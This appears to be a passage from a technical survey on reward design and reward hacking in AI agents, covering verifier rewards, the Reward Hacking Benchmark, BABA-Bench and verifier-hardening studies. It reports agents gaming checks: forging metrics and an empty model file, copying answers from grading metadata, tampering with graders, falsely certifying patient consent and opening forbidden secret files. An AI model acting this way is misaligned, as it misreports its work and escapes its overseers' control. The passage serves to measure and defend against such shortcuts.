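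| Behaviour | Citation | Swap | Answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Correct answer from memory, one empty search with a valid citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correct answer that uses the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer that uses the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |

An empty search doubles the reward of an agent that already knows the answer. Using the evidence earns even more, so the overall incentive is right, but the citation score rewards an empty search as much as one whose evidence the agent uses. Multiplying the citation and swap scores would remove the reward for an empty search.

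The swap also tests only the statement about helpfulness, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant text but still ignore it when writing the answer. The judge of supporting evidence guards against this early in training but has little influence later.

A judge model gave the trained agent an average score of 67.4% across seven question sets, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same general search tools. A measure that compares the words of the answers, which needs no judge, also improved on both sets used for training, from 50.3 to 54.9 and from 61.2 to 68.3. Part of the gain may come from the agent's initial training on examples written by GPT-5. Those examples alone produced a much weaker agent, but Ma and colleagues didn't give DeepResearcher the same initial training.

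Adding a deliberately irrelevant tool tests more directly whether the agent uses tool results. Such a tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions from 38.9% to 31.8%. The agent trained with evidence swaps fell only from 45.6% to 43.9%, as one would expect if it noticed when a result was useless. Training was also more stable and reached a higher final score with two swaps per episode than with one, although the description of that experiment gives no figures.

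### Charging more for an unchecked mistake

A developer can also link the value of a check to whether the final decision was right. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge model to decide whether a computer-use agent has completed its task. The judge sees recent screenshots and can give a verdict immediately or first send a second model to *probe* the computer, for example by opening a settings menu that the screenshots don't show.

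Probing changes the state of the computer, and rerunning the agent may not recreate the same final state. The judge therefore gets only one attempt at each case, and training can't compare verdicts reached with and without a probe. Wang and colleagues build the comparison into the reward instead, using the task's own test to determine the correct verdict.

| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
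|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A probe costs the judge 0.3 if its verdict is right and saves it 0.4 if the verdict is wrong. If an immediate verdict is right with probability a, and a verdict after probing is right with probability b, their average rewards are

immediate verdict: a − 0.7(1 − a) = 1.7a − 0.7

verdict after probing: 0.7b − 0.3(1 − b) = b − 0.3

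Suppose instead that the developer gives every verdict the reward it would earn without a probe, and adds a flat bonus of 0.2 whenever the judge probes. The next table compares the two designs. An empty probe leaves the chance of a right verdict unchanged, and a useful one raises it to 95%.

| Chance of being right without a probe | Immediate verdict | Empty probe, conditional charge | Useful probe, conditional charge | Empty probe, flat bonus |
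|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.12 |

With the flat bonus, an empty probe always raises the expected reward, even when the judge is almost certain. With the conditional charge, it does so only when the judge's chance of being right is below about 57%. A judge choosing between success and failure can usually be right at least half the time, so this leaves only the narrow range between 50% and about 57%. Once the judge is more than about 82% sure, even a perfect probe lowers the expected reward.

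The same numbers would work badly for an agent doing the task itself. Suppose a coding agent repairs 20% of bugs, and its developer uses this schedule with a test run in place of the probe. Submitting without a test averages −0.36, while running a test and ignoring the result averages −0.10. The judge can choose the more likely verdict, but the coding agent can't turn a probable failure into a success by changing its answer, so on hard tasks it would always gain from an empty test. Both averages are below 0, so the agent would do even better by quitting if that carried no penalty.

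The trained judge appears to use its probes. On OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks, it agreed with the task's own test 82.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% when it couldn't probe. In 33 cases where the deciding evidence was missing from the screenshots, it looked for relevant evidence in 61.9% of its probe actions, compared with 47.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 using the same probing model. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% of actions to 5.5%.

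Across desktop, phone and web tasks, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 74.1% agreement, compared with 69.6% before training and 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. It also used 48–60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4. These gains come from the whole training process, which began with about 1,270 examples from a larger model. On the desktop tasks, the examples raised agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test a flat bonus or a reward for correctness alone, so we don't know how much the conditional charge contributed.

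When used to train another agent, the trained judge probed in only 4.3% of cases and still disagreed with the task's own test in 18.6%. The untrained judge probed slightly more often, in 5.7% of cases, and disagreed in 22.2%. The trained judge was better, but it may have relied too much on the screenshots. A larger penalty for wrong verdicts without a probe would encourage more checking, but it would also widen the range in which the judge gains from an empty probe. Changing the penalty from −0.7 to −1.0 would raise the upper limit of that range from 57% to 70%.

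## Measuring skipped steps: the Reward Hacking Benchmark

A developer who rewards verification steps, or penalises agents for leaving them out, also needs to know how often agents skip them. Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark to measure this and other shortcuts in finished models. Agents can solve every task honestly, without taking a shortcut.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, where it can run shell commands, execute Python and edit files. It has 15 minutes per task, and its prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. The main tasks come in four families of six steps each.

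| Family | Early steps | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Clean event logs, extract features, train a model | Evaluate the model on hidden data |
| Log forensics | Find an anomaly in a log and trace its cause | Write a repair script that works on hidden data |
| Performance optimisation | Find the slow part of a program and speed it up | Run within a memory limit that the grader measures |
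| Multi-file reconstruction | Rebuild a dataset from fragments and patch it | Handle hidden kinds of corruption |

Thaman runs the steps on their own or in chains of up to seven. In a three-step log chain, the agent finds the time window of an anomaly, lists the requests inside it and matches each request to its stored data. The grader recomputes hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) to check every step against the one before, so it rejects an intermediate file with the right format but the wrong contents.

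Each run gets two separate results. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the expected output to check whether the work is correct. A separate check applies fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses to detect shortcuts, and the *exploit rate* is the share of runs in which it detects one. A run can be both correct and an exploit. In one log task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of grading metadata and copied the answers from it in two tool calls, while solving the task without the shortcut takes about eight. The exploit rate counts all detected attempts, including those that earn no credit.

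The rules sort shortcuts into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Copying answers from a metadata file beside the task |
| Tampering | Editing the script that measures a program's speed |
| Sequence manipulation | Skipping a required step and forging its output |
| Proxy gaming | Submitting a one-entry report because the format check requires only one entry |
| Special-casing | Looking up answers by the file names in the visible tests |
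| Denial of evaluation | Running past a time limit because timeouts don't count towards the score |

The last example works like Composer's broken calls, which avoided a bad score because Cursor discarded them. Thaman's grader gives no credit for such attempts.

### Skipping a step and forging its output

*Sequence manipulation* means making progress on later steps without doing the earlier work they require. An agent might skip a mandatory verification step, forge a marker that records a step as complete, or write a final report without the files it is supposed to summarise.

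In Thaman's main example, an agent has to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. A checking script in the workspace requires a model file and a report with three accuracy measures (precision, recall and F1). DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script and worked out that the script never loads the model. It then made up values for the three measures and created an empty model file, which passed the check. The hidden recomputation exposed the forgery, which the agent had described in its reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

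An appendix gives the invented values as 0.847, 0.812 and 0.829. It describes its excerpts as reconstructions of recurring patterns, so the exact numbers may be illustrative. The F1 of 0.829 follows from the other two values, so checking whether the numbers agree with one another would not have exposed them as invented.

The next table shows how much work different checks would force the agent to do.

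| Check | Cheapest way to pass |
|---|---|
| The model file exists | Create an empty file |
| The three measures agree | Invent numbers that agree |
| The file loads as a model | Save an untrained model |
| The measures match a recomputation on hidden data | Train a crude model and measure it honestly |
| Repeating the specified training gives the same model | Do the training |

The last check works only if training is deterministic, meaning that the same data and settings always produce the same model. Thaman designed the training step this way.

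Monitoring the agent's reasoning would catch some of these cases. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as efficient or practical. The other 28% contained no such rationale for a monitor to detect.

### Results for 13 models

Each step has a standard and a harder variant. The success rates in the table come from the main results.

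| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
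| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Sequence manipulation was the most common category, at 31% of exploits, followed by leakage at 24%. Forged steps may be more common than this suggests, because when a run triggers several categories, Thaman assigns the primary one by a fixed order that puts tampering first. For example, a run that forges a file and also edits the grader has tampering as its primary category.

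The samples are small because a single run can cost $5 to $50. Thaman used ten instances per family and 35 chains for each model. The published confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 observations per model, which would be 240 single steps and the 35 chains. Finding no exploits in 275 observations is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The gap between o3 and the Claude 4.5 models is still clear, but the samples are too small to reliably rank the four models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9%.

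The rates for individual families are harder to reconcile with these numbers. With about 69 observations per family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%, yet Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in every family.

Thaman also checked the classification rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were borderline false alarms, in which the agent had only listed a directory. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, but a sample of 50 is too small to show that the rules miss none. If 3% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still include none of them about 22% of the time. Counting missed exploits at that rate would raise the 13-model average exploit rate on standard tasks from 4.6% to about 7.5%.

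### Why the DeepSeek comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text, but their later training differed. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with a gap of at least 11.7 percentage points in every family.

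But DeepSeek also trained V3 with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero, unlike V3, had no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and reasoning placed inside the right tags. Its higher exploit rate could come from that narrow reward, the lack of instruction-following examples, or both. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

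*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after training for reasoning. One of its eight test settings is much like the invented metrics case. The agent must complete a list of data-entry tasks, but one of the instruction files is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will test whether every item has an answer. Inventing an answer without reporting the missing instructions counts as gaming.

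Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. It rose 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1, whereas Thaman's rate for R1-Zero is about 23 times that for V3. The tasks differ, but R1 also had supervised fine-tuning and a later stage of reinforcement learning based partly on human preferences, which R1-Zero lacked. This makes it more plausible that the lack of these stages contributed to R1-Zero's high rate.

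The two OLMo models are probably the cleanest comparison, because the earlier one had already learned from examples of reasoning. The later one was also trained with reinforcement learning and a second method based on preferences between answers. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%, but the earlier model may already have picked up some gaming from its examples, which came from models trained with reinforcement learning. Ability also affects the comparisons, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on data entry to reach the point where they could cheat. The evidence supports a link between reasoning training and shortcuts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

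### Longer chains and harder steps

Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Longer chains give an agent more chances to take a shortcut, but this alone would produce a smoother curve. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%. If each step had the same independent chance of an exploit, the 8.1% rate would mean about 1.7% per step, with overall rates of 6.5% at length four and 11.2% at length seven.

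Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the agent can't check for itself. In the first four steps of the data pipeline, for example, the agent can compare its output with a schema or count the rows, and correct its work until the check passes. In step 5, the grader uses hidden data, so the agent can't tell whether more honest work would improve the result, and an invented result looks no worse to it.

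This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With five chains per length and 13 models, 8.1% is only about five of 65 chains. Thaman also saw exploit rates rise with length in chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating dates and comparing version numbers. The average rate for those chains at length five was 2.3%. They don't have the same hidden fifth step, so length probably has some effect of its own. A developer could separate the two explanations by moving the hidden evaluation to step 3 and seeing whether the jump moves with it.

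Harder variants offer better evidence that difficulty affects the exploit rate. They have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median honest solution takes 23 tool calls, up from 12 in the standard version. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rises from zero for the two Claude 4.5 models aren't significant on their own, so the evidence comes from the consistent increase across models.

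Thaman attributes the increase to agents turning to shortcuts when honest work becomes more complex than cheating. The harder variants are meant to offer the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but they also contain more decoys. Under Thaman's access policy, agents shouldn't use decoys, so some of the increase may come from having more forbidden files to open.

### Taking the hardening apart

Thaman then added four defences to the environment, separately and together.

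| Defence | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or a random code must pass from one step to the next | 5.2% |
| Explicit step verification | The agent must leave evidence that it carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The agent can't edit the grading files, and malformed output fails | 3.8% |
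| All four | | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed, falling from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all four. The starting exploit rate is higher than the 4.6% average for standard tasks, possibly because it was measured on tasks that include some of the harder variants.

*Explicit step verification* is the defence that most directly targets skipped steps. In a chain, the grader already recomputes hashes of earlier outputs. This can detect a wrong file, but an agent could still pass by copying the right answer from a leaked file. Step verification also requires evidence that the agent did the work, such as a log from a tool it had to run or a token it can't forge.

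On its own, step verification lowered the exploit rate by 2.1 percentage points, or about 32%. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits, which would be about 2.0 points of the original 6.5%. The similar figures suggest that the check mainly stopped sequence manipulation, but Thaman doesn't break down the remaining exploits by category, so step verification may have left some forged steps in place and prevented other shortcuts. An agent can also pass by ritual checking, since the log doesn't show whether the agent used the result.

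Hardened boundaries had the largest individual effect. Their strict parsing is *fail-closed*, so an output with a missing or ambiguous field fails instead of receiving a default value. This stops an agent from benefiting from malformed reports, but it also fails an honest agent that makes a small formatting error. Reduced file access removes the opportunity to cheat. Thaman reports that o3 solved the task honestly once it could no longer copy from the metadata file.

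The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 5.7 points the defences achieved together, so the defences overlap. For instance, a forged file might fail both a strict format check and a recomputation. Even so, the combination left less than a quarter as many exploits as the best single defence.

#### What training would do with the remaining exploits

These results come from finished models, which don't learn from one run to the next. The exploit rate was lower in the hardened environment, where shortcuts were missing or harder to use, but this doesn't establish whether a model trained there would stop looking for them.

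Whether training makes the remaining exploits more common depends on whether they earn reward, which the exploit rate doesn't measure. Suppose 0.8% of a model's attempts at a hard task use a shortcut that always earns 1, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. About 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain the shortcut, which would earn roughly 0.8 more on average than honest attempts, so training would make it more common despite its initial rarity. If the verifier gave the shortcut 0 instead, it would earn 0.2 less on average than honest attempts, and training would make it rarer.

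Models may keep attempting shortcuts after training, even when the shortcuts earn nothing. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,300 attempts at very long software projects, with verifiers designed to resist cheating. They reviewed the logs with help from a language model and found an exploit attempt in 13.8% of runs. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. None of the bypasses they identified earned reward, which is encouraging for training, although they note that their review could miss exploits that leave no trace.

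### Measurements on newer models

Developers have since released newer versions of all the model families in Thaman's test. Later studies cover several of these versions, but they count different behaviour:

- Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents machine-learning tasks with flaws in the data that could inflate the visible test score. They judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking.
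- Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed successful runs for deliberate cheating, most often by copying a published fix from the repository's history.
- Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, checked whether agents followed the required procedure while helping simulated patients obtain care.

The table shows how widely the rates vary for Anthropic's models.

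| Model | Behaviour counted | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Thaman's six categories, standard tasks | 0% of runs | Thaman |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploiting flaws in the data | 76.1% of runs | Prasad and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Submitting a verifier bypass | 0.5% of runs | Desai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deliberate cheating on software repairs | 24% of passed tasks | Luo and colleagues |
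| Claude Fable 5 | Deliberate cheating on software repairs | 73% of passed tasks | Luo and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Deliberate cheating on software repairs | 11% of passed tasks | Luo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Breaking a procedural rule | 36% of successful runs | Vasudevan and colleagues |

A low rate on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another, and the ranking of models can change as well. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed reference solutions and tests in a folder that agents weren't supposed to explore. Among the four models they also ran on another benchmark, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on their own benchmark and least often on the other. But like Thaman, they found more cheating on harder tasks.

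Newer models aren't consistently better or worse. On the software repairs that Luo and colleagues reviewed, the rate was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for its GPT-6 Astra. They don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models may have had different access to the repository's history and the internet during the tests.

#### Skipped permissions in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* gives the best recent evidence on skipped prerequisites. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 simulated cases from real ones, such as getting a walker for a patient with two kinds of insurance. At each action, a program checks whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence. Across 14 models, agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common violation was acting without a required permission, usually the patient's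 consent.

In one case, the agent had to certify on a form that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent. In all 16 runs that achieved the outcome, the agent falsely certified this, so the form, like the empty model file, recorded a step that hadn't happened.

The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 24% in the middle group and 45% in the hardest. This resembles the increase on Thaman's harder variants, but saving effort doesn't seem to explain it. Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that followed the procedure. When runs by the same model on the same case are compared, the difference falls to six steps, but the runs that broke a rule are still longer. An agent may save a step by not asking for consent, but its whole run is usually no shorter.

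Many of these agents apparently failed to identify the steps the case required. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified plan, the share of runs that achieved the outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. General guidance helped less. Agents that read the instructions on consent still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that didn't. For this kind of omission, a gate that specifies the missing permission would probably help more than a larger penalty, because the agent may not have identified the step it skipped.

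## Testing the defences: scripted cheats and training runs with a known true outcome

Benchmarks like Thaman's measure shortcuts in finished models, but a developer needs to find a faulty reward before training on it. The easiest way is to run a *scripted cheat*, a shortcut written by hand, in the environment and confirm that it earns no reward. If it does earn some, the reward needs fixing. A model in training might still find a shortcut that earns reward even when the scripted cheat fails. To study that, researchers run training experiments in which a separate program records whether each attempt truly succeeded, and they keep its result out of the reward.

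### An agent that does nothing

The simplest scripted cheat ends the episode without acting, and it should score zero. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the goal state is then the unchanged starting database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which pasted the whole database into its reply, reached 40%, because the benchmark graded a few answers by searching the reply for the right text.

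Some newer models also failed to beat the empty response. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, on 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30% and GPT-4.1 scored 16%.

Used as a training reward, this scoring could teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent completes 20% of the possible tasks and correctly refuses 60% of the impossible ones. It averages 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.35, while an agent that does nothing averages 0.38. A better fix than deleting the impossible tasks is to count an unchanged database as success only if the agent explicitly refused and there is a record that it looked up the booking. Deleting those tasks would remove the problem, but the agent would then never practise justified refusals.

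Besides checking that an idle agent scores zero, the developer has to compare that score with the average for honest attempts by the model in training. In the opening repair job, quitting at once scored 0, which passes the first check, but honest attempts averaged −0.1, so quitting was the better choice.

### Testing the checks themselves

The tests in Poolside's repair tasks must reject an empty solution and, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, accept the original fix. These checks, together with filters for code quality and popularity, leave 30,000 to 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 public code changes. But the checks use only these two solutions, so they would keep a task whose tests also accept a hard-coded answer.

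*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each check separately. It builds business tasks from reusable parts, with starting data from public datasets. A model then writes the request, a reference solution and a list of checks. Positive checks cover changes the agent must make, and negative checks cover records it must leave alone.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent may pay invoices over 10,000 only if someone has approved them. In a small version, invoice A is for 12,000 and has approval, while invoice B is for 15,000 and doesn't. The reference solution pays A and then posts a message to the finance team. The positive checks are "A is paid" and "the message exists", and the negative check is "B is unpaid". Jiang and colleagues admit an environment only if it meets five conditions.

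| Condition | In the example | Fault it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, every positive check fails and every negative check holds | Both invoices are unpaid and there is no message | A check that an idle agent satisfies |
| After the reference solution, every check holds | A is paid, the message exists and B is unpaid | A check that nothing can satisfy |
| For each positive check, removing some step from the reference solution makes it fail | Without the payment step, "A is paid" fails | A positive check that tests nothing |
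| Each negative check fails in at least one possible state | Paying B breaks "B is unpaid" | A negative check that tests nothing |
| A reset restores the starting data | A is unpaid again and the message is gone | Leftovers from an earlier attempt |

The first condition rules out reward for doing nothing, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed that an idle agent earns none.

The third condition can miss skipped steps because it requires every check to depend on some step but allows a required step to have no check. If the model that wrote the environment had left out the check on the message, all five conditions would still hold, and an agent could skip the message and still get full reward. A developer can catch this by deleting each required step in turn and confirming that some check fails.

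The condition also removes only steps that change data, so it doesn't cover the approval lookup. Invoice B catches some skipped lookups, because an agent that pays everything without looking will pay B and fail. To catch a skipped lookup that never affects the final data, the checks would have to read the log of tool calls.

Many environments met all five conditions and were still faulty. Jiang and colleagues admitted 4,662 environments in one round, and a capable agent solved 71.6% of them at least once in eight attempts. They traced 52% of the unsolved ones to a check that required something neither the request nor the rule had stated. In another 23%, a record or tool was missing or inconsistent, and the other 25% were sound but hard. The conditions can't reveal an unstated requirement, because the reference solution already meets it. In an environment with this fault, honest work gets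 the same reward of 0 as quitting, so any step penalty makes quitting the better option. After repairs, the share of environments solved at least once rose to 88.3%.

Training on successful runs also lowered two models' scores by five to eight points on a test of declining irrelevant tool calls. Every request in *LegoEnv* calls for at least one change, so the environments never reward an agent for declining.

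### Cheats that do the whole job

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) requires each grader to score every honest solution 1 and every scripted cheat 0 before release. The release includes three tasks, with four different honest solutions and 40 cheats. Most cheats do the entire job honestly and add a single violation, so unfinished work can't explain the zero. Each job has two honest solutions that use different methods, which makes it harder to accidentally fit the grader to one method.

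In one task, the agent writes a small software library and reports the outcome of its last test run. One of the 17 visible tests fails for every correct implementation, so the honest report is "failed". The cheats include reporting a pass without running the tests and reporting a pass from a run on older code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed this task honestly in all 16 episodes.

Ghosh builds the tasks on seven principles:

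1. The grader judges what an action did, and ignores the wording of commands and the agent's transcript.
2. The agent can act only through channels that the environment records.
3. The recording software is out of the agent's reach and signs each entry, so any later edit is detectable.
4. Each requirement scores 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if every requirement scores 1.
5. The honest solutions and cheats are part of the task, and each newly found hole becomes a new cheat.
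6. Anyone with the signed record can recompute the reward offline.
7. Every change produces a new version, which must pass all the scripts again.

The signed record revealed a violation that the final state would not have shown. In another task, the agent replaces a leaked access key, and the instructions forbid it to open a file that holds other services' secrets. Three Claude 5.5 models opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes: Haiku in seven of its eight, Sonnet in three and Opus in one. They usually did so while searching the whole folder for leftover copies of the old key, which meant opening every file. The agents were being thorough rather than saving effort. When Ghosh added a paragraph that restated the limit for this search, no agent opened the file in another 24 episodes, and the number of episodes that met every requirement rose from 11 to 23. The paragraph changed both the position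 and the wording of the rule, so it's unclear which change helped.

### Repairs that reject honest work

Models can also search for cheats that a developer hasn't thought of. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work, and didn't let them see the verifiers' code. A judge model confirmed an exploit in 409 tasks, or 22%. In the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, it confirmed exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. The researchers read the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no false alarms. These figures measure how many tasks an agent can cheat on when asked, whereas Thaman measured how often agents cheat unprompted.

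Zeng and colleagues then automated the repairs. They first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only the files it needs to grade. One model then looked for exploits with the verifier's code in view, another proposed a repair, and the search started again on the repaired version. A repair had to pass three tests before they accepted it:

- A reviewer confirmed that it hadn't weakened the checks or changed the task.
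- Every recorded honest solution that they could replay still passed.
- A new agent, with no hints, could still solve the task.

The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as shares of attempts. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had made the repairs.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code visible |
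|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repaired, with the three tests | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, without the three tests | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The attack results need to be read alongside the rate at which honest work passes, because a verifier that rejects everything would have no successful attacks. The last row is best on attacks alone. Replaying honest solutions seems to have protected the pass rate for honest work the most. Without the replay, that rate fell to 87.6%, whereas dropping either of the other tests left it slightly above 91.2%. The fresh attempt did catch at least one bad repair, which excluded a file that a new honest solution needed, even though all 11 recorded solutions had passed with that repair in place.

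Rejecting honest work can lead the agent to quit early again. Suppose an honest repair attempt succeeds 40% of the time, earns a reward of 1 when it does, and incurs 0.3 in step penalties, for an average reward of 0.1. If a stricter verifier rejects a quarter of the correct repairs, the average falls to 0, the same as the agent would get by quitting.

### Training with the true outcome on record

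*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the true outcome is easy to compute. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. Training rewards the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. The researchers separately check the answer against the original numbers and target, and they use this check only for measurement. An attempt counts as a shortcut if it passes the test with a wrong answer.

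Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Other models learned to cheat after first imitating about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating in more than 96% of attempts.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on that model. A strict prompt against changing the tests quickly suppressed the cheating, but the share of truly correct answers fell to zero. This would have looked like a success if they had recorded only the cheating rate. Penalties also brought cheating below 20%, while correct answers kept increasing. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best, with almost no cheating and about 78% correct answers.

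The penalty p reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 1 − p. At the largest value tested, 0.75, a cheat still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure, so honest work earned more on average only where it succeeded over 25% of the time. The penalty could work here because the model could solve most of the problems, but on a task with a 10% success rate, cheating would still earn more on average than honest work.

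Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two other sets of programming problems. On HumanEval, a judge model flagged as cheating 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests after training with no penalty, and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, the share fell from 14% to 3%. The HumanEval rate was 3% before this training, so even with the largest penalty it stayed above its original level.

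*Countdown-Code* covers only open cheating within a single response. It doesn't test whether an agent stops early or skips a step during a long task.

### When the detector misses some cheats

The penalty in *Countdown-Code* had a nearly perfect detector, because a model can pass the test with a wrong answer only by changing a file. Another open test environment is designed for studying less reliable detectors. In it, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, is trained on programming problems, and its code can replace the function that tests it. The prompt gives the function's name but doesn't mention that the model can replace it. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. In every training run without a defence, cheating became common within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated in 79% of responses.

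A correct solution in this environment earns 3 and correct formatting earns 0.5. An undetected cheat therefore earns 3.5 and a well-formatted honest failure earns 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that catches 90% of cheats, the average reward for cheating is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, honest work averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so cheating earns less. Below a success rate of 10%, cheating earns more, even though the detector catches nine cheats in ten. More generally, if an undetected cheat earns B, honest work averages V and the detector catches a fraction d, the penalty has to exceed

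(B − V) / d

For a problem the model never solves, this is (3.5 − 0.5) / 0.9, or about 3.33. A penalty of 4 would be enough, but a correct solution that the detector wrongly flagged would then score −0.5, less than a wrong answer.

The training results broadly fit this account. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate and a penalty of 3, the model ended up cheating in one of three runs. A detector that used the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three penalty runs ended in cheating. A judge model was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheats. With a penalty, it still gave some protection against cheating, although its many false alarms made the trained model worse at programming. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well a detector worked, though with only three runs per design, the differences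 could easily be due to chance.

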